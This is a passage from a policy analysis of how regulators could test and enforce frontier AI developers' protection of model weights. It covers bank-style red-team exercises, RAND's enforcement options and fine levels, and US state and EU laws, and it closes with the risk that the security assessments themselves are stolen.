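Neither scheme gives a pass or a fail. British regulators publish common findings from CBEST tests without naming the firms. These include weak or badly stored passwords, out-of-date software, accounts with more access than they need, staff who fall for deception and monitoring that misses intruders. More than a decade after the scheme began, some of the best-regulated companies in Britain still have these problems. The tests evidently find weaknesses that remain after certification and self-assessment, but new ones still appear despite the testing.

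### A bank-style test for model weights

An AI developer could adapt the method fairly easily. The regulator and the company would choose a target, such as the weights of the most capable unreleased model, and place a dummy file of the same size beside them. Intelligence specialists might write one scenario in which the attacker uses a back door in network equipment and another in which a state has recruited a contractor. The red team would then try to carry the dummy file out of the building or send it out over the network.

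If the red team gets stuck, the control group can give it what testers call a leg-up, such as a login to a researcher's laptop, so that it doesn't spend the remaining weeks trying to break in. Leg-ups also let a private team imitate some of what a state could do. The team may not have a zero-day for the company's remote-access software, but the control group can give it the access that one would provide. The test then shows whether someone already inside could copy the weights, and whether anyone would notice.

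### Twelve weeks against several years

Even with leg-ups, a simulated attack is much smaller than the operations developers worry about. Ten testers working for twelve weeks put in 120 person-weeks. The standard state operation RAND describes has 100 people working for a year, which is 5,200 person-weeks, or about 43 times as much. A top-priority operation has 1,000 people working for three years, which is 156,000 person-weeks, or 1,300 times as much.

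The testers also have to obey the law. They can't bribe an engineer, threaten someone's family or intercept a supplier's delivery without permission. They can ask to be given what such methods would have obtained (a "leg-up"), but only if someone has thought of the attack. For example, nobody will give the testers decrypted traffic from a link between two data centres unless someone suspects that the link's encryption devices have a flaw.

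A single test is weak statistical evidence as well. If a red team tries once and fails, the 95 percent upper limit on the chance that a similar attempt would succeed is 95 percent. Ten independent failures would lower the limit to 26 percent, as the earlier calculation showed, but the tenth test would come 27 years after the first if tests were held every three years. A fast-growing developer would change too much in that time for the early results to still apply, so it would need several red-team attacks a year, each from a different starting point.

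If ten people on a twelve-week contract get the dummy file out, a state almost certainly could too. Threat-led tests can therefore show that a developer is unready for a state attack, but passing one can only modestly raise confidence that it is ready. Government hackers could make a pass stronger evidence by using their own zero-days, as Nevo proposes, though they may be reluctant to reveal these to a private company.

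### Four ways to make developers accept a review

No regulator has a scheme like CBEST for frontier AI developers. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues studied seven US compliance schemes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and sketched four options for AI. RAND, which published the report, also wrote the security scale and apparently used it to rate two companies, and has now proposed ways to enforce it.

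| Option | Who checks | Strongest sanction | Security achieved, in RAND's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory federal standards | A Commerce Department institute, with government penetration testers | Halting training or deployment | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | An accredited assessor the developer chooses | Loss of federal business | Medium |
| Industry certification | An outside auditor accredited by the industry body | Public loss of the certificate | Medium to low |
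| Self-regulation with government help | Whoever the developer invites | None | Low |

Of the four schemes, RAND expects only the mandatory one to cover every developer of high-risk models. It would sort models into tiers by the amount of computing used to train them, with the strictest rules above 10²⁶ operations. Developers in the top tier would submit a security plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours and undergo attacks by testers from the NSA or CISA. The rules would protect whistleblowers who report a developer's false claims.

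The authorisation scheme would extend FedRAMP, the government's vetting of cloud services. Mitch and colleagues suggest security equivalent to SL4 for models that handle data on law enforcement or critical infrastructure, and SL5 for those that handle secret and top secret data. A developer could avoid the requirements by not selling to agencies that handle such data, and the requirements might never cover its unreleased models.

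Their case studies are a useful warning about underfunded regulators. The US health department's staff for investigating breaches of medical privacy fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, at one point to 60 people, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. Some scanning tools that payment companies use to prove compliance missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses still received certificates. Cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than a decade without an update. An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to inspect, which should help, but decade-old guidance would be useless to it.

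### Would a fine be large enough?

RAND suggests that fines for critical violations could start at $10 million, with perhaps another $5 million for each day the developer leaves the violation unfixed. After 90 days, the total would be $460 million. In the earlier example, stricter isolation that left 5 percent of Anthropic's computing capacity unused would cost the company about $500 million a quarter, so over the first quarter the fine would cost nearly as much as the precaution.

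Over a whole year the precaution would cost much more. RAND suggests capping total fines at a share of annual revenue, for instance 2 percent. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its rate from the first half of 2026, the cap would be about $650 million, while the idle capacity would cost roughly $2 billion. A company that cared only about money would pay the fine rather than take the precaution. The power to stop a training run would worry it far more, although Mitch and colleagues found that regulators use their harshest sanctions sparingly.

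Thiergart suggests rewarding developers that reach a given security level with cheaper electricity or exemptions from some building rules. These rewards would make it even more important for the rating to be independent, because a developer could save a great deal of money by finding a lenient assessor.

### What the law requires now

Existing laws mostly require developers to describe their weight security rather than let anyone test it. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by people inside or outside the company. The framework must also explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law sets no minimum level of protection, and a developer can comply without letting an outsider try to steal the weights.

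New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 called for protections against sophisticated attackers, but amendments agreed with the governor brought the text close to that of California's law. The act creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already enforces cybersecurity rules for banks. That experience could help if New York ever required bank-style tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, Illinois has passed a comparable law, SB 315.

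The EU's AI Act goes further and requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and the physical infrastructure they run on. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Signatories have to state which attackers their defences are meant to stop, and these must include at least insiders and non-state outside groups. They also keep a register of every place the weights are stored. The code lists outside security reviews and simulated attacks among the ways to check the defences.

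A March 2025 draft of the code set SL3 as the minimum, but the final text lets each developer set its own security goal and doesn't explicitly require protection against states. Developers may also replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same objectives. METR (2025) notes that the code calls for a "state-of-the-art" framework that goes beyond best practice, so a regulator could still object to a goal that was far too modest.

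The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can request documents and appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Meta refused to sign the code but must still comply with the act. The EU therefore has the strongest legal basis for an outside review of weight security, although the most important weights and the people who guard them are mostly in the United States.

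### Who would license the evaluators?

American proposals differ on who should be allowed to assess a developer. In *After Mythos* (2026), Rosen and Covino call for federal accreditation of the organisations that audit frontier developers. Accreditation could be a legal requirement, a condition of government contracts or just a mark of quality. They also want the NSA to extend its existing industry partnerships to developers and the data centres that hold weights, to help detect intruders.

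By contrast, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence, The Next Web reported after Politico published the draft in October 2026. The Next Web also reported that safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would override some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

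Licensing could keep out evaluators who are unqualified or too willing to please developers, but it could also leave too few to do the work. Only a small number of people can judge defences against a state, and many of them have worked for the developers or would like to. Licensing also doesn't guarantee quality, as the Defense Department's trouble vetting assessors for its contractors shows. Without licensing, though, a developer could keep looking until it found an evaluator who asked easy questions.

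RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a US executive order under which developers can voluntarily give the government early access to certain models. This access lets officials learn what a model can do, but not whether someone could steal it. Rosen and Covino point out that existing evaluation agreements seem to cover only models that companies intend to release, which leaves out some of the models most worth stealing.

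### A report that thieves would want

A thorough assessment lists the ways into a company, so a state could save months of work by stealing it. The chemical industry has faced a similar risk. The US government used to collect vulnerability assessments and security plans from high-risk chemical plants in an online tool run by CISA. In January 2024 an intruder got into the tool. CISA found no evidence that anyone had taken data, but warned the plants that their assessments and plans might have been exposed.

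A developer also can't assume that its report would be safe with an intelligence agency. On 4 December 2026, the New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of breaching several US agencies, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). The affected systems included sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI.

Attackers may also target the assessors themselves. In 2020, the intruders who had compromised SolarWinds' software also stole the tools that the security company FireEye used to simulate attacks. Each assessor with access to the weights is also one more person a state could bribe or threaten. If each person poses a 0.1 percent yearly risk, as assumed earlier, adding five assessors to a list of 50 people would raise the total yearly risk only from 4.9 to 5.4 percent. A careless assessor who kept copies of everything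 on a laptop would add much more.

These dangers are a reasonable argument for keeping details secret, but not for refusing a review. The weaknesses exist whether or not anyone writes them down, and a state with a year to look may find them on its own. A company can require assessors to work on its premises and devices, and can fix the worst problems before anyone writes the full report. European banks' supervisors receive a summary of the findings and the plan for fixing them. SB 53 similarly lets developers remove sensitive details from what they publish if they explain why and keep the full version for five years.

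The public needs much less detail than the people repairing the defences. A developer could publish that ten testers, with two leg-ups, had spent twelve weeks in the spring trying to copy a dummy file from every system that held its newest model. It could add that they succeeded once, that the security team took nine days to notice, and that a second team failed by the same route after the repair. A spy would learn little that would help with a theft, while a customer or legislator would learn more than from an SL3 rating. British regulators can hide individual banks' results by combining them, but that would work poorly for frontier developers, because there are so few that their staff and rivals could often guess which company had which weakness.
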